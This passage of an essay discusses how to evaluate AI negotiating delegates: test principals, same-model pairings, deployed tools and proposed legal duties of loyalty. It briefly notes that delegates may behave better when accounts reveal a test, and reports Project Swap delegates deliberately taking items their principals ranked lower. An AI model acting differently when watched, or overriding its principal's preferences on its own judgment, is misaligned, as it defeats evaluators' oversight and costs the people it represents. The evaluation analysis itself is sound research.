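A firm with many small contracts can assign them at random to two delegates, or to a delegate and a human buyer. If both approach the same supplier, one may use up a discount that the other would have won. A marketplace can limit such effects by assigning whole regions to one delegate or the other, but this makes the estimates much less precise. If prices within a region move together, 1,000 negotiations in 20 regions provide closer to 20 independent observations than 1,000.

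Comparing prices is the only one of these methods that an individual principal can easily use. It works well for standard goods but not for something like a used bike. It also fails if most of the market has the same problem. If delegates everywhere discuss only the price, 85 may well be the going rate for slow delivery, and the buyer's deal will look normal. The evaluator also needs to know the other terms of the deals, because a few contracts for fast delivery at 105 would show that something better was available.

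Logged cases are easier to re-run when both sides were AI systems, because the evaluator can use the counterpart's actual model instead of simulating a person. Anthropic re-ran Project Swap's trading floors this way. The evaluator still needs both sides' briefings, which a marketplace may have but a principal almost never will.

When the counterparts are human, the evaluator has to infer their aims from what they wrote. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated pipeline that extracts buyers' intentions from large numbers of bargaining dialogues. The paper's benchmark covers 9,892 products in 622 categories and checks at each turn whether the seller's delegate has kept track of those intentions. A pipeline like this could give a simulated buyer realistic goals. But buyers rarely reveal the most they would pay,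 which an evaluator needs to know to calculate the seller's shortfall.

Test principals supply that number. The evaluator opens an ordinary account, briefs the delegate as a customer would, and already knows which deals would be acceptable. Researchers have tried such briefings in simulation. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, gives each delegate a principal with price limits, deadlines and restrictions on pickup and payment, and instructs the delegate not to reveal the principal's true ceiling.

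An evaluator can learn more by using test principals that differ in only one respect. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) applied this approach to AI shoppers in a mock store. The researchers showed a model eight products 200 times, shuffling only their positions on the page. They then rewrote one product's description and repeated the 200 trials to measure how its share of purchases changed. In a negotiation, two test buyers could make identical requests with limits of 120 and 140. The seller can't see either limit, so if the second buyer pays much more, its delegate is probably revealing the limit or bargaining less hard because the limit is higher. Some difference would be reasonable, because the second buyer has more to lose if the deal fails and should take fewer risks.

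A regulator that plants only one test principal learns nothing about the counterpart's limits. With a marketplace's cooperation, it could plant both a buyer who values speed at 30 and a seller for whom speed costs 10, and steer them towards each other. It would then know the whole Pareto frontier and could measure the joint loss directly in a real market, with the delegates that real customers use. Such tests cost money and waste other traders' time, so there will never be many of them. The delegates may also behave better if something about the accounts shows that they are being tested.

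### When both sides use the same provider

A firm's own logs are the easiest evidence for it to get, but they become much less informative when its suppliers use the same provider. Suppose the buyer in the delivery example is a firm with 1,000 orders on file. In 980 of them, the supplier's delegate runs on the same model as the firm's, and they agree on slow delivery at about 85. All of these deals are within the limit of 90, and the deal rate is close to 100%. In the other 20, the supplier's delegate runs on a different model and brings up delivery speed, and the parties agree on fast delivery at 105.

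Each order from those 20 suppliers gained the firm 25 instead of 15. But a report that tracks only prices would show them charging 24% more than the rest, and the firm might drop them. Even if the firm notices the larger gain, it can't be sure that the supplier's model caused it, because suppliers who choose another provider may differ in other ways.

The effect of an upgrade is equally hard to see. If a provider improves its model for buyers and sellers on the same day, prices may hardly move, as the 23 cents in Project Deal suggest. A firm comparing its prices before and after would conclude that the new model made no difference, even though keeping the old one would have cost it money in every deal.

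How copies of a model divide the surplus can also come to look like the market norm. In Liang and Xu's simulations, GPT-5.2 won 38% of the surplus and Qwen3-Max won 59% from the same seller, but a firm that had only used GPT-5.2 would have no reason to suspect that its share was low. Liang and Xu caution that they measured these shares under one common set of prompts, so a firm with its own instructions could get quite different results.

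The provider could compare same-model pairs with mixed pairs across all its customers, but it sells to both sides and may not want to publish the results. A firm can run a partial test itself by randomly sending a tenth of its negotiations through another provider's delegate. In those negotiations, its delegate would no longer share a model with counterparties that use its usual provider, although a difference in results could still come from the other model's skill.

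### What deployed systems disclose

Independent evidence on deployed systems is scarce. *FishBargain* (2025), written by the developers of the haggling tool on Xianyu, reports that the tool helps people with little time or bargaining skill to make more deals. Those extra deals benefit a seller only if the terms are better than the seller's alternative. To measure harm in procurement systems such as the one Walmart uses, an outsider would need to know what the same suppliers would have agreed to with a human buyer.

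A saving measured against the supplier's opening quote can't replace that comparison. If a supplier quotes 100 for something that others sell at 90, and the delegate settles at 92, the firm saves 8% on the quote but pays about 2% more than the others charge. Similarly, a delegate in Fan and colleagues' simulated shops could score 0.50 for bargaining just by accepting the opening quote.

Their simulation also suggests that purchasing records overrepresent easy counterparts. The toughest of the six types of honest supplier made up 11% of the honest suppliers listed (48 of 424) but received only 4.8% of the money the models spent with honest suppliers. Each of the other five types received at least 14%. If real delegates also buy less from tough suppliers, a firm that averages over its completed orders will learn little about how well its delegate negotiates with them, or about what the firm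 missed by buying elsewhere.

### What a duty of loyalty would require

Several recent proposals would make the law treat a delegate, or the company behind it, somewhat like a lawyer or a trustee. In July 2026, U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would let users of large online platforms appoint an AI delegate and would impose duties that no contract could waive. The table is based on the June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill as introduced contains similar duties.

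| Duty in the draft | What an evaluator would have to measure |
|---|---|
| Don't benefit at the user's expense | Whether the delegate's choices change when its provider earns more from one of them |
| Cause no reasonably foreseeable harm | How often the delegate signs individually irrational deals |
| Follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations | The result against both the mandate and the user's interest |
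| Act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person | What people achieve in the same seat |
| Keep real-time records and show them to the user on request | Whether the records are complete enough to re-run the negotiation |

Slow delivery at 85 might satisfy all these duties. The delegate gained nothing from it, the buyer did better than with no deal, and the delegate followed its instructions. If ordinary people would also have overlooked delivery speed, the delegate was as careful as the draft requires. Yet the two principals lost 20 between them. The records wouldn't reveal the loss either, since they cover only the delegate's actions and leave out offers it never made.

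The draft would let the Federal Trade Commission recognise independent bodies that set standards and periodically assess delegates against them, provided that no single provider supplies most of a body's revenue. Such a body could test delegates better by running test principals across many providers. It would have to keep its false-alarm rate low because, under the draft, each affected user counts as a separate violation when fines are set.

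Academic proposals focus on conflicts of interest. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, want developers and deployers to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users towards their own partners, use customers' data only for the task at hand, and get consent before high-stakes actions. They argue that private lawsuits alone couldn't enforce these rules, because users can't see the breaches and each one usually does little harm.

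An evaluator could test for steering by adding a commission to one option and checking whether the delegate recommends that option more often. None of the four obligations directly requires a delegate to bargain well, so a delegate with no conflicts of interest could satisfy them all and still accept every first offer. A provider that represents both buyer and seller arguably has a conflict of its own, even if nobody pays a commission.

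*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) proposes writing the duties into a contract and testing whether a delegate's visible behaviour honours them. Given such a contract, GPT-4o-mini passed 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. Seven is a small sample, since a model that failed a third of such cases would still pass all seven about 6% of the time. The same model often signed individually irrational deals in Liang and Xu's negotiations, so a delegate can evidently follow a contract's rules on disclosure and confirmation and still be unable to tell when a price loses money.

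Loyalty would be easier to assess if users signed a document setting out their delegate's task and rules. Anthropic has considered this and has consulted law firms about how delegates should negotiate with each other, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times. The report also says that some of the more cooperative delegates in Project Swap deliberately accepted books their principals ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Without a record of what each principal had agreed to, an evaluator can't tell whether that was a breach of loyalty or a favour the principal would have wanted to do. A signed document would at least show whether the principal had allowed it before the trading began.
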